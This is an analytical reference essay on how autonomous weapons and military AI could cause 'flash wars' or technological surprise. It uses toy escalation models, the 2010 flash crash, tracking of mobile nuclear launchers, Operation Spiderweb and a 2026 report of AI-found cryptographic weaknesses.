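Michael Horowitz, who later presented the Pentagon's 2023 directive, examined the danger in *When Speed Kills* (2019). According to GovAI's *Michael C. Horowitz on When Speed Kills*, he focused on autonomous weapons' greater operating speed and the reduced human control over choices in battle. These tend to go together, because a commander who insists on approving every shot gives up most of the speed. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Crises* (2018) likewise warns that the need to react quickly could make people in or on the loop a liability, and uses the Phalanx gun as its example.

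An exchange could also begin without a false signal. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) describes a fictional scenario in which leaders who want to look tough during negotiations write stricter "red lines" directly into their drone fleets. One fleet crosses a line, the other side's automatic reply crosses a deeper one, and leaders who want to stop the exchange look weak to their own public. The scenario's ending, in which almost everyone dies, depends on many further assumptions. But governments could plausibly each write a rule that makes sense as a threat without knowing how it would interact with the other side's rule.

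Having a person in the loop would not necessarily stop the escalation. The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law's *Preventing a flash war* describes software that warns of Russian tanks crossing the Suwalki Gap, the strip of land where Poland meets Lithuania, and proposes several responses. With only minutes to act, commanders could not verify the warning and might accept the software's advice. If the other side's commanders relied on similar software, the exchange would take minutes instead of seconds, but each side would still be reacting mainly to the other's machines.

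### What decides whether the exchange grows

This toy model uses invented numbers to illustrate escalation, not to forecast it. Suppose each response is *k* times as strong as the opponent's last act, and one response follows every two seconds. After *n* responses, the latest act is *kⁿ* times as strong as the first.

| Time since the first act | Responses | Strength if *k* = 0.9 | Strength if *k* = 1.1 |
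|---|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 5 | 0.59 | 1.6 |
| 30 seconds | 15 | 0.21 | 4.2 |
| 1 minute | 30 | 0.04 | 17 |
| 2 minutes | 60 | 0.002 | 304 |

An officer might consider a reply roughly proportionate if it is 10 per cent stronger than the attack. But if both sides keep replying this way, after a minute the latest act is about 17 times as strong as the first. If each reply is instead 10 per cent weaker than the act before it, the exchange has almost died out by then.

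Whether the exchange grows depends on *k*, not on speed. If a person took two minutes to approve each response, the same 30 responses would take an hour and the last would still be 17 times as strong as the first. But the two governments would have had that hour to telephone each other. The fear of a flash war therefore combines the claim that automated replies would tend to be stronger than what provoked them with the claim that nobody would have time to notice. Writers on the subject usually argue for the second claim at length and say much less about the first.

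The two sides can follow different rules. If one replies at 1.3 times the strength of the last act and the other at 0.8 times, each pair of responses multiplies the violence by 1.3 × 0.8 = 1.04, so it grows slowly even though one side always replies with less force than it received. If that side replies at 0.7 times instead, the product is 0.91 and the violence subsides.

The model leaves out a good deal, including ammunition. Suppose that each side has 100 drones with one shot each, the exchange starts with a single shot, and *k* is 1.1. The side that fired second runs out of shots just after one minute, when the two sides have fired almost 200 in total. Ammunition therefore limits how far the swarms can escalate, and the war grows further only if other forces join in. Those might be ships and aircraft whose crews take orders from people.

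A shrinking exchange can still do harm. If *k* is 0.9, the acts add up to nearly ten times the size of the first, which could be enough to kill people and create a crisis even though the machines stopped by themselves.

### Why neither side can rehearse it

Altmann and Sauer argue that armed forces could not test the interaction between opposing automated forces beforehand, and that nobody could work out all its possible outcomes. If each of 200 drones can be in only ten states, there are 10²⁰⁰ possible arrangements, and no test programme could cover more than a tiny fraction of them.

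The first claim is mainly about secrecy. The outcome depends on both sides' software, and neither government will show its own to the other. An enemy who knew what made a swarm fire could stay just short of that limit, or provoke the swarm at will. Engineers can build a mock opponent from intelligence reports, but a small error in their estimate may reverse the result. In the example above, testers who believed that the rival replied at 0.7 times the last act would see every trial die away, but the real exchange would grow if the true figure were 0.8. The rival could also change its software the next day, which would make the earlier results unreliable.

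Scharre told the 80,000 Hours podcast that good test results don't show what the enemy will do or how the two sides' systems might interact. The setting may also be unfamiliar. In *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications*, Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025) explain that AI models' performance often drops quickly outside their training conditions, even when the differences would seem irrelevant to a person. Repeated adjustment can add to the problem. If a weapon is trained on many kinds of terrain but tested and adjusted only in temperate Europe, it may become so well fitted to Europe that it performs badly in the tropics, even though its training covered them.

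In one particularly troubling example, a system patrolling a border might classify warning shots as an attack and return fire, or recommend doing so. Soldiers fire warning shots to avoid a fight, so this error could start the exchange of fire they were trying to prevent. Tests against other machines might never include warning shots and so fail to reveal the problem.

Still, a designer can make the interaction safer without predicting all of it. In the model, a swarm that always replies at half the strength of its rival's last act will damp any exchange, as long as its rival replies at less than double strength. Engineers could check this against many hypothetical rivals without knowing the real one's rule. But the swarm would also reply at half strength to a genuine attack, and its owner may lose the battle.

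### Rare errors and shared software

Even very reliable swarms will make mistakes if they meet often enough. Suppose, again as an illustration, that the chance of an encounter setting off a false exchange is 1 in 100,000. Over 10,000 independent encounters, the chance of at least one is

1 − (1 − 0.00001)¹⁰'⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 9.5 per cent.

Two rivals with 30 encounters a day would reach 10,000 encounters in about eleven months. The arithmetic is the same as for the 1,000 dispersed units discussed earlier, but here the risk accumulates over time rather than with the size of the force.

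It is also hard to show that an error rate is this low. To be 95 per cent confident that the true rate is no higher than 1 in 100,000, testers would need about 300,000 realistic trials without an error. They would have to repeat at least some of these trials whenever either side made a significant change to its software.

The figure of 9.5 per cent assumes that errors are independent, so an error in one encounter does not make an error in another more likely. Shared software breaks this assumption. Altmann and Sauer describe software as "effortlessly copied", which is why autonomy could spread cheaply, but copying also gives every drone in a fleet the same blind spots.

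Suppose the 10,000 encounters come in 100 batches of 100, each along one coast in the same evening light. If all the drones run the same software, and in each batch the light causes either all of them or none to make an error, there are only 100 separate chances for something to go wrong. The chance of any incident falls from 9.5 per cent to about 0.1 per cent, but an incident would consist of 100 false attacks at once. The average number of false attacks is 0.1 in both cases.

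Fewer but larger incidents are probably worse for crisis stability. An officer could dismiss a single stray shot as a fault and believe the other side's explanation, but a hundred simultaneous shots would look like a planned offensive. The owner could also mistake a lack of incidents for safety, because a serious flaw shared across the fleet might not show for years.

Rival swarms may even have the same software flaw. Altmann and Sauer expect armed forces to take much of the technology from the civilian market, and they warn that hackers could steal the software. If both swarms mistake the same glint for a rocket flame, both may fire, and each side would then have some evidence that the other shot first.

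The assumption of independence is even weaker in a crisis. Within the same few days, governments send out more patrols, bring them closer together and may tighten the rules for opening fire. An error rate measured in a quiet year could be far too low during a crisis.

### A market crash and a $23.7 million textbook

Civilian software has produced runaway interactions of this kind. The best-known is the "flash crash" in American markets on 6 May 2010. The Securities and Exchange Commission and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) investigated it, and the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* (2010) lists the findings their staffs released that September.

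*Crash Cart*, a statement by CFTC commissioner Chilton (2010), recounts that markets were already nervous that day about economic news from Europe, and that by mid-afternoon sellers were struggling to find buyers. One institutional firm then used a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts worth more than $4 billion. E-minis are futures contracts that track the S&P 500 index of large American companies.

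WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash* explains that the program entered sell orders equal to 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. This rule is sensible if high volume means that many people want to buy, but it works badly if other programs are merely passing the same contracts among themselves. If 10,000 contracts were traded in a minute, the program would sell 900 in the next. If rapid reselling raised the volume to 50,000, it would sell 4,500, even if no new buyer had appeared.

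High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell in fractions of a second, passed contracts around in this way. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* quotes the regulators as saying that the price of the futures fell by about 3 per cent between 2.41 and 2.44 p.m. Then, in the 14 seconds from 2.45:13, high-frequency traders exchanged more than 27,000 contracts, about 49 per cent of all trading, while adding only about 200 to their holdings.

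An automatic safeguard then stopped trading in the futures for five seconds. CME Group, which runs the exchange, reported that the market reopened at about 1,056 and rose more than 40 points in the next three minutes.

The second case, which Altmann and Sauer recount, is much smaller and simpler. In April 2011, the price of an out-of-print biology textbook on Amazon's marketplace rose within weeks to $23.7 million because two sellers were using programs that set prices in response to each other. Nobody had bought the book by the time one of the sellers intervened.

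Automated rules that look harmless separately can easily escalate when they respond to each other. Suppose that one seller always undercuts its rival by 1 per cent, while the rival always charges 27 per cent more than the first. Each round of updates multiplies the price by 0.99 × 1.27, or about 1.26. A book that started at $50 would pass $23.7 million after 58 rounds, about eight weeks at one round a day. The seller who undercuts might think it was pushing prices down. The same arithmetic applies to two swarms replying at 1.3 and 0.8 times the last act, because the product of those multipliers, 1.04, is also above 1.

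Both cases show that programs following their owners' rules can together produce an outcome no owner wanted, but the cases are weaker evidence about war.

In the commercial examples, someone could stop the escalation, because an exchange has central control over everyone who trades on it and the bookseller could change the price. CNAS's *A Million Mistakes a Second* (2018) notes that regulators can take a stock offline when its price moves too fast, but that battlefields have no such fail-safe. This makes the military case worse, and later proposals for "circuit breakers" between armed forces try to address it.

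A market price can also return to its old level within minutes, but a five-second pause in a battle would not bring back the people and ships already lost. Both governments would then have a reason to keep fighting that they did not have a minute earlier.

Other differences suggest that automated forces are less prone to runaway escalation than trading programs. Trading programs interact constantly and can place orders at almost no cost, while a drone has to reach its target and can usually hit it only once. Traders also choose to react to tiny price changes because they profit from them. A navy gains nothing by firing at every small movement across a strait, so it could set its weapons to ignore most of them.

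People also contributed to the crash. According to the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law, human investors made the fall worse by selling parts of their portfolios. Chilton concluded that "there was no one culprit", and Euromoney's *Securities trading* reported that the official findings did not convince everyone in the industry. Similarly, a human supervisor who is expected to calm a fast exchange between automated forces may escalate it instead if they join late and frightened.

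### Weapons take time to arrive

Most weapons take time to reach their targets, however quickly software decides. The table adds this travel time to the toy model's two seconds per decision. It assumes that each side waits for the previous attack to arrive before replying.

| Weapon and distance | Travel time | Time for 30 responses |
|---|---|---|
| Laser or jammer within line of sight | Almost none | 1 minute |
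| Missile flying 1 km a second, from 10 km | 10 seconds | 6 minutes |
| Drone flying at 150 km/h, from 2 km | 48 seconds | 25 minutes |
| Missile flying 1 km a second, from 300 km | 5 minutes | About 2½ hours |
| Intercontinental ballistic missile | 30 minutes | About 15 hours |

This is a strong objection to the more dramatic versions of the argument. A war between continents cannot move as fast as trading on a stock exchange. Altmann and Sauer themselves say that officers could check false warnings of nuclear attack during the Cold War because bombers took hours to arrive and ballistic missiles took 10 to 30 minutes. Faster software does not remove that delay, because it came from the distance the weapons had to travel.

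A government with a secure second-strike capability also gains little from retaliating before incoming weapons force it to, and usually does better to wait for more sensors to confirm or refute the warning. Horowitz's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* suggests that automation could even give leaders more time to think by recognising a launch faster.

Forces can respond before an attack arrives. If a swarm launches its missiles when it detects the other side's launch, both sides may have fired everything before the first missile lands. Travel time then delays the damage but not the launches. That delay still helps if the two sides can order their weapons to turn away in flight, which depends on working communication links.

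Another reply is that a fast exchange could trigger a slower war. Cyber operations are the usual example because they involve almost no travel time. Suppose an automated defence traces an intrusion to a rival's network and breaks into that network in return. The rival's defence does the same, and within a minute one of the programs has entered a command network that also serves nuclear forces. The network's owner might see this as preparation for a first strike and put its missiles on alert, which would alarm the other side. People would then have hours to make decisions, but those decisions would be based on a misreading of the intrusion.

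This seems plausible, and Horowitz accepts that command systems shared by nuclear and conventional forces could endanger the nuclear ones even in a conventional war. But several things would have to go wrong together: someone authorises programs to break into foreign networks without seeking approval each time, a program reaches a sensitive system, and the system's owner misreads what it finds. Officials would also have hours in which they could ask the other government what happened. The result would be more like an ordinary crisis that begins very badly than a flash war, though still well worth avoiding.

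Travel time therefore confines a pure flash war to short distances, electronic attack and computer networks. Scharre told 80,000 Hours that it might take several decades for the pace of war to exceed what people can manage. He described the current domain of machine control, in air and missile defence, as "very narrow", but expects it to grow.

### Leaders want to keep control

Governments might decline to field forces that could start a war by themselves. Horowitz argues that leaders dislike limiting their own options, and that armed forces want weapons that work and that they control. He describes the difficulty of validating AI in critical systems as a key obstacle to the American military adopting it. In its 2022 review of nuclear policy, the Pentagon promised to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to a president's decisions on using nuclear weapons.

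Uncertainty may also restrain governments. Grauer (2020), in *Article Review 137*, reports Horowitz's argument in *When Speed Kills* that the speed of autonomous weapons could encourage a first strike, but that a government might hold back because it distrusts its own weapons and does not know how the enemy's are programmed to respond. The uncertainty that makes the interaction hard to test may therefore also deter leaders from starting it. This is a good argument about deliberate attacks, but uncertainty does much less to prevent escalation from a false sign at step three, because no leader decides anything there. Fear of the result can only have an effect earlier, when leaders choose where to send the swarm and what it may do.

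Competition could weaken that caution. In 2016 Robert Work, then the US deputy defense secretary, said that the United States would delegate such authority only for things faster than human reaction, "like cyber or electronic warfare". Altmann and Sauer quote him as adding that a competitor might be more willing to delegate, and that the United States would then have to decide how to compete. Scharre calls the danger an "arms race in speed", in which each side automates further because it expects the other to. Work's exceptions also make leaders' restraint less reassuring, because travel time gives the least protection in cyber and electronic warfare.

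Leaders may also misjudge how much control they are giving up. Horowitz describes three stages in the use of a new technology. At first people overrate it, later they trust it too little, and with experience their expectations come to match what it can do. He considers the first stage the most dangerous, since overconfident commanders might take more chances in a crisis. A leader who believes that a swarm will fire only at real attackers may not feel they have lost any control.

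Leaders are likely to be much more cautious about automating nuclear weapons than small drones. A president who insists on approving every missile launch might still let a patrol craft return fire automatically, because that decision seems minor. NTI's *Risky Business* reports that Horowitz saw "some risk" in automating early warning, but a potentially "large risk" to crisis stability from conventional uses of autonomy. He also warned that fighting at machine speed could hasten defeat as well as victory.

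Some historical evidence supports the sceptics. According to Grauer's summary of her work, the political scientist Caitlin Talmadge found that nuclear, precision-targeting and command-and-control technologies rarely created pressure to escalate by themselves during the Cold War. More often, they sped up pressures that political and military choices had already produced. Her finding is more consistent with a flash war during a severe crisis than with one that starts in a calm period between governments with no quarrel. Horowitz, writing in 2026, thinks the evidence on AI and strategic stability is still too limited to settle the question.

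### Machines that hold fire

Designers could also program a swarm to delay returning fire. Altmann and Sauer report that supporters of autonomous weapons argue machines could do this because they have no instinct for self-preservation. A frightened sailor, by contrast, may fire at a false alarm. In the toy model, a side that never returns fire has a *k* of zero. Its restraint alone ends the exchange after the first shot, provided the other side only ever responds to attacks.

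Whether a swarm's owner can risk waiting to confirm an attack depends on how much the first strike would destroy. Altmann and Sauer assume that a swarm under attack must use its weapons or lose them, but they also expect many swarms to consist of cheap, disposable drones. If an opening attack could destroy five drones out of 100, a government trying to avoid a war should readily accept that loss to confirm the attack before responding. The pressure to fire at once is much greater if the attack could disable most of the swarm, or if the drones are guarding something irreplaceable, such as a ship with 300 people aboard.

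A machine could shoot down an incoming missile without attacking the vessel that launched it, as the Phalanx does to protect its ship. Interception gives the other side's software little to respond to. But swarms can overwhelm a defence that only intercepts, and attacking the launcher may be the only way to stop the next wave. Altmann and Sauer note that some systems commonly described as automatic defences already target the source of incoming fire.

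The order to hold fire is also hard to write. Scharre gave the example of a commander telling soldiers that they may defend themselves but must not start a war. Soldiers can follow such a vague instruction because they understand what their commander is worried about. Scharre thought AI systems might understand the consequences in the same way, but he doubted that they necessarily would. His interviewer pointed out that developers can train language models to be flexibly cautious, unlike systems that follow a fixed rule about distances and sensor readings.

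An enemy could exploit any restraint the designers build in. If a swarm always waits ten seconds before it fires back, an attacker who knows this has ten seconds to strike without facing return fire from it. The owner therefore has a reason to keep the delay secret. But a rival that doesn't know about the delay has to plan for a swarm that fires immediately, and may set its own weapons to do the same.

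## How could military AI cause a technological surprise?

Rivals cannot tell from outside that a swarm is designed to wait ten seconds before returning fire, so they may learn of the delay only in battle. Technological surprise can also come from a government's own weapons, and spying on a rival's laboratories will not prevent that.

Sputnik, the satellite that the Soviet Union launched in 1957, is the usual example of surprise by a rival. Americans already knew that a satellite was possible, but according to *Anticipating and Navigating Strategic Technological Surprise* (Langan Riekhof and Lin, 2026), they were shocked that a country they thought backward had launched one first. The US government responded the next year by creating the Advanced Research Projects Agency, now called DARPA. The first Soviet atomic test, in August 1949, surprised Americans because it came at least five years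 earlier than their intelligence agencies had expected.

Neither event started a war. A government that discovers a rival's new capability in peacetime has time to develop a response. The same discovery is more dangerous during a crisis, when leaders may feel they have to act before the rival can use the capability.

In CNAS's *Technology Roulette* (2018), Richard Danzig, a former US navy secretary, described how a military could be surprised by its own systems. He expected complex and opaque technologies to produce accidents, sabotage and "emergent effects", which arise when parts interact, as when a swarm converges on a mistake. The American security establishment would therefore sometimes "lose control of what it creates". Military superiority doesn't help much with this, because deterrence discourages attacks, not accidents. It may even increase the danger, because rivals soon copy successful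 weapons, often with less money and care for safety, and their accidents can harm Americans too. Danzig concluded that the United States should help its opponents keep control of their own weapons. He thought keeping humans in the loop would be of "little and declining benefit".

Danzig said that nobody could reliably estimate the size of these risks, so his argument is about their direction. *Machine Failing* (2024) examines military accidents to which software contributed and finds that procurement officials and contractors had made choices during development that set users up to fail. If that is typical, many failures will surprise the crew even though they were foreseeable, and better engineering could prevent some of them.

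One event can also surprise both sides. If a swarm malfunctions and flies in a way nobody has seen before, its owner has lost control of it, but a rival may mistake the malfunction for a secret capability.

### Software, shop-bought parts and new connections

Governments usually get some warning of a new missile, because its maker has to build a factory and carry out test flights that satellites can watch. A software update, however, can change what a weapon does without changing how it looks. Suppose a government plans to defend a strait by jamming, because its rival's drones fly home when they lose contact. The rival then updates its whole fleet overnight so that the drones continue their attack instead. The defender may find out only when jamming fails.

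*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes how inspectors enforced the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, which banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but not the outwardly identical SS-25. The two carried different warheads, so inspectors could tell them apart by measuring the neutrons each emitted. Software has no comparable emissions to measure, so an inspector would have to examine the code itself. The owner would want to keep that code secret, and could install a different version the day after the inspection.

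Updates can surprise a weapon's owner too. A crew that spent months learning how the weapon behaves may find some of that knowledge out of date after an update, particularly if the update was meant to change something else.

Commercial technology makes surprise more likely because it spreads quickly and outside the military programmes that intelligence agencies watch. Langan Riekhof and Lin give the example of consumer quadcopters, which were designed for hobbyists and aerial photography but which soldiers in Ukraine turned into reconnaissance aircraft, artillery spotters and small bombers. Satellites have become lighter, less expensive and more capable. Fetter and Sankaran (2024), in *Emerging technologies and challenges to nuclear stability*, compare the French SPOT satellites of 1986 to 1993 with the SkySats that Planet now operates. A SPOT satellite weighed 1,800 kilograms, cost $200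 million to build and could make out details of about 10 metres. A SkySat weighs 110 kilograms, costs less than $5 million and can make out details of half a metre.

Linking familiar systems can also give them new uses. *On Optimism About New Military Technologies* attributes the coalition's 100-hour ground victory over Iraq in 1991 to precision weapons, wide-area surveillance and stealth aircraft working together under networked command. The United States had been developing these technologies since the 1970s. Linking systems matters even more for finding what an enemy has hidden.

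### A launcher among a million trucks

Mobile missile launchers survive by being hard to find. Suppose that a country has 100 launchers on its roads among a million similar trucks, and a rival's image-recognition software flags 99 per cent of the launchers but also 0.1 per cent of the trucks. The software produces 99 correct alerts and about 1,000 false ones, so only one alert in eleven is right, which is too unreliable for planning an attack.

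Now the rival adds a different kind of sensor, perhaps one that detects radio signals, with the same error rates but errors independent of the first sensor's. If the rival counts only vehicles that both sensors flag, 98 launchers remain and about one truck. The combined search is very accurate, although either sensor alone would be nearly useless. A government that had studied the sensors separately might therefore have felt safe.

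The accuracy depends on the two sensors making independent errors. If the owner puts out 500 decoys that fool both sensors, only about one alert in six is a real launcher. The sensors may also be less accurate than their makers believe. According to War on the Rocks, Rafael Loss and Joseph Johnson argued that there are very few images of real nuclear launchers to train software to tell them from commercial trucks.

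Even without decoys, the attacker has to find every launcher to avoid retaliation. If there are 100 launchers and it has an independent 98 per cent chance of finding each one, its chance of finding them all is about 13 per cent, and on average two would survive.

Launchers also move. Fetter and Sankaran report that 21 SkySats can photograph a given place about six times a day, and that Planet plans to raise this to as many as 30. A launcher driving at 50 kilometres an hour can travel 200 kilometres between pictures four hours apart, so it could be anywhere in a circle of about 126,000 square kilometres. With 30 pictures a day, the circle shrinks to about 5,000 square kilometres. This is a large improvement for a commercial system, but it applies to one place at a time, and optical satellites can't see through cloud.

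*Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, by Horowitz, points out that to destroy a launcher, an attacker who has found it still has to pass its location to a weapon, and that the launcher can drive away while the weapon is on its way. If the weapon takes half an hour to arrive and the target location is not updated in flight, the launcher could be anywhere in a circle of about 2,000 square kilometres, even if the attacker knew its exact position when firing.

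Submarines are even harder to find. An attacker could place sensors in narrow passages, such as the gaps between Greenland, Iceland and Britain, and use AI to distinguish a submarine from background noise. Horowitz doubts that this would make the oceans transparent. Underwater drones have little room for power and equipment, messages travel badly through water, and covering even the known passages would take very many sensors.

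### How much could an attacker find today?

The vulnerability of nuclear forces to attack differs greatly between countries. According to *Fractional Orbital Bombardment Systems* (2026), it is extremely difficult to imagine an attack that destroys a large share of American nuclear forces, which are spread across hundreds of hardened silos, bombers that can disperse and submarines that patrol undetected.

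China's forces look much weaker. CSIS's *Is the Hunt Back On?* estimated the effects of an American first strike using a model that the Chinese scholar Wu Riqiang developed in 2020. It found that China should expect none of its silos to survive an attack today, and no more than two or three silo-based missiles to survive one in 2035. A strike in the 2030s might leave at most 22 mobile launchers, with fewer than 30 working warheads between them, even if the force had been on high alert. China's missile submarines are far noisier than American or Russian ones, and in a crisis they would probably have to stay in waters from which their missiles could not reach most of the United States.

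AI explains only part of that weakness. The silos are vulnerable because they cannot move and American warheads are accurate, and outside researchers found them in commercial satellite pictures. CSIS also thinks trying to exploit the advantage would be dangerous. The attempt would use too many warheads if Washington kept half its deployed arsenal in reserve against Russia, and American aircraft might not be able to loiter over China looking for launchers. Thirty warheads could still destroy many cities.

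Israel's campaign against Iran in June 2025 gives some evidence of how well a military can hunt missile launchers. Israel had prepared for years, including by smuggling drones into Iran, and said it destroyed 120 launchers. Iran's first two waves of retaliation contained 150 ballistic missiles, and later ones only tens. The campaign was much more successful than the American search for Iraq's Scud launchers in 1991. But by Israel's own count, the 120 launchers were a third of Iran's force, and a nuclear power would need only a few surviving launchers to retaliate.

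An attacker would also have to succeed at several tasks at the same time. AI Frontiers' *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* lists the requirements for a disarming strike, which include destroying the submarines within minutes, destroying the mobile launchers and preventing the victim from firing on warning. If each of these three tasks had an independent 80 per cent chance of success, the attacker would manage all three only about half the time. Instead of hunting for submarines and launchers, the attacker might disable the networks that carry launch orders or build missile defences good enough to stop the surviving missiles, according to a podcast episode that Rodriguez presents.

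For now, a reliable disarming strike on the United States or Russia seems out of reach, but a weaker nuclear power has reason to worry. Horowitz says the danger would grow if AI and related technologies advanced faster than most experts assumed. He illustrates expert opinion with a 2017 survey, whose average respondent thought AI might conduct mathematical research by itself in about 45 years. By late 2026 AI models had found new weaknesses in the mathematics behind encryption, so software for recognising launchers may also improve much sooner than such surveys implied. The obstacles under water are more durable, because better software alone does not improve batteries or carry a signal through the sea.

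### What a frightened owner might do

A government may react to a rival's missile-tracking system long before the system works, because it cannot inspect the software and has to guess how capable it is. FPRI's *The Hunt for Mobile Missiles* (2020) reported that the United States, China and Russia were sharply increasing their investment in finding mobile missiles, and warned that countries with such missiles might respond by building more. Building more is expensive and may alarm the rival, but it doesn't raise the immediate risk that anyone will fire by mistake.

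The owner could also respond by sending its mobile nuclear launchers out of their garrisons at the first sign of trouble. This would be rational, since China's mobile missiles survive much better on high alert than in peacetime in the CSIS model. But the rival's satellites would then show nuclear launchers leaving their bases in the middle of a crisis. *Modeling the Performance of the Burevestnik Nuclear-Powered Cruise Missile* (2026) describes a similar problem with a Russian weapon that could stay in the air for a long time. Russia might launch it early as a warning and to protect it from attack, and the United States might read the launch as preparation for a strike.

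The owner could also plan to fire as soon as its sensors report an attack. Tracking the missiles would then not help an attacker, because they would leave before anything could hit them, but a false alarm would be far more dangerous. China has the strongest reason among the large powers to consider this, but it had only three early-warning satellites in orbit when CSIS made its assessment. The owner could also authorise local commanders in advance to fire, to make sure that somebody can, but this carries the risks that Savitsky's torpedo illustrated.

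Fetter and Sankaran suggest that states could use the same technologies to deceive an attacker, and could replace a few large warning and communication satellites with many small ones, which would be harder to disable. A government with reliable warning and believable decoys has less reason to keep its missiles ready for immediate launch. The danger is probably greatest when the technology for finding missiles has improved but the means of protecting them have not.

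### When belief and performance differ

Technological surprise depends on what leaders believe a technology can do. In Horowitz's three stages, leaders first overrate a technology, then distrust it, and finally judge it accurately. A government that overrates its own system will be surprised when it fails, and one that distrusts a technology may be surprised when a rival's version works.

Horowitz gives examples of both too much trust in technology and too little. He cites experiments by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick, in which people with a very reliable but imperfect automated aid did worse at a monitoring task than people with no aid. They missed events that the aid did not report, and followed its advice even when their training and correct instruments contradicted it. In the American Civil War, the Union army's leading generals distrusted breech-loading and repeating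 rifles, which were already mature, and preferred muzzle-loading guns. This probably hurt the army's performance.

In the crisis calculation from the start of this reference, a leader's overconfidence can reverse the decision. Suppose that striking first is actually worth −95, because enough enemy missiles would survive to retaliate, but the leader trusts a new tracking system and believes a first strike is worth −40. Being struck first is worth −100 and peace is worth 0, so if the leader thinks an enemy attack is 60 per cent likely, waiting is worth −60. The leader strikes because −40 is better than −60, but the true value of −95 is worse than waiting.

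A leader who distrusted the system would err by waiting instead, so distrust is fairly safe with an attack system. It can be harmful with a warning system, because an officer who ignores good software may miss its evidence that an alarm is false. Horowitz suggests that a little distrust might still be a useful hedge in missile warning.

Two governments judge the same tracking system, a complication that his three stages do not address directly. Its owner may learn from failed exercises that it performs badly and keep quiet about it. The rival, hearing only the owner's boasts, may put its missiles on alert against a threat the owner no longer believes in.

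### Do confident states take fewer risks?

Horowitz predicts that states will take more risks with automation if they doubt their ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack. This would apply to North Korea and perhaps Pakistan. The few available cases give the prediction mixed support.

The United States mostly fits the pattern that states with secure forces are less tempted to automate their nuclear systems. Its forces are secure, its officials have sounded unenthusiastic about AI in the core of the nuclear system, and its air force chose to put a crew aboard the new B-21 bomber. But security does not remove the temptation entirely. *Out of the Loop Again* (2025) quotes two American authors, Lowther and McGiffin, who suggested in 2019 that the United States might need "an automated strategic response system based on artificial intelligence" because they feared that faster and stealthier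 weapons would leave too little time to respond. Their proposal did not become policy, but it shows that confidence in a country's current forces does not rule out anxiety about the future.

Russia fits the theory less well. Horowitz expects most countries to avoid uncrewed nuclear weapons if these would reduce their control, but he admits that Russia is "a large caveat". It has been developing Poseidon, an uncrewed underwater vehicle meant to carry a large nuclear weapon, and Russian sources have discussed uncrewed nuclear bombers. Yet according to the study of the Burevestnik, experts see no imminent collapse in Russia's ability to retaliate. Horowitz explains Russia's interest partly by its weak conventional forces, which make it rely on nuclear weapons earlier in a war. That is plausible, but if doubts about either nuclear or conventional forces can explain a state's behaviour, few cases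 could contradict the theory.

China fits the theory less easily. Its second strike is weak on the CSIS estimates, and Chinese strategists have written about their worries over American non-nuclear weapons, so if the theory is right, China should be interested in automation. Instead, it joined the United States in November 2024 in saying that humans should control nuclear weapons. This is weak evidence, because such a statement is easy to make and neither government can check the other's software, but it at least suggests that fear for a second strike doesn't lead directly to automation. Leaders who distrust their own officers may also weigh the risks and benefits of handing control to machines differently, which would make it hard to isolate the effect of second-strike confidence.

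If Horowitz is right, better tracking makes a rival less confident of its second strike, which gives the rival a reason to automate its nuclear forces. The tracking system's owner may overlook the risk of having to face those automated forces.

### Operation Spiderweb

On 1 June 2025 Ukraine attacked bomber bases deep inside Russia with small drones hidden in cargo trucks. The operation took 18 months to plan. The targets included Tu-95 and Tu-22M3 bombers, which can carry nuclear weapons and which Russia will struggle to replace.

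The drones were less autonomous than some accounts of the attack suggest. Ukraine's Security Service, which carried out the attack, said that operators controlled them remotely with help from AI. By its account, some drones that lost their signal continued along a planned route, and their warheads detonated when they reached the designated target. People had therefore chosen the targets in advance, which makes the drones closer to semi-autonomous weapons under the American definition. The service's account does not show how many drones completed their attacks without an operator or how well those drones performed.

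Estimates of the damage vary widely. CSIS reports that Ukraine successfully targeted 40 aircraft, and cites experts who thought the attack might have damaged or destroyed up to 70 per cent of Russia's operational strategic bombers. American officials estimated at the time that the drones had hit about 20 aircraft and destroyed about 10.

By either estimate it was a surprise by a rival, but the technology was familiar because both armies had been using small drones for years. Russia had not expected them to come out of trucks thousands of kilometres from the front. Hiding the drones and getting them close to their targets mattered more than their autonomy, and an attacker without AI could have achieved much of the effect.

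Spiderweb also partly tested the fear that conventional attacks on nuclear forces will lead to nuclear war. Ukraine damaged part of Russia's nuclear forces, and Russia did not respond with nuclear weapons. But Russia still had its land-based missiles and submarines, so the attack did not threaten its ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack. A state that kept most of its nuclear weapons on a few airfields might have reacted very differently.

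### A flaw in the mathematics

In the other recent case, which did not involve a weapon, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced on 5 December 2026 that they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased AI models. The weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics and had always been there. The companies did not name the algorithms or publish their methods. They said that the findings posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the new American standards for post-quantum cryptography, which use different mathematics and are meant to resist quantum computers.

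The companies had told the American authorities first. On 2 December three US agencies said in a joint statement that the discoveries did "not present an immediate and widespread threat" (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). On the same day the NSA, the American signals-intelligence agency, told operators of the most sensitive government networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to the new standards (NSA, 2026). The two messages are compatible if officials think an attack is some way off but replacing the equipment will take years.

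Britain's National Cyber Security Centre heard about the discovery from its American partner through classified channels. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* that the agency's chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, confirmed that the discovery was new and valid and concerned algorithms in current use, but said there was no immediate threat. The agency kept its 2030 deadline for the most important systems, and Whitehouse said that post-quantum encryption already protected about 70 per cent of British internet traffic.

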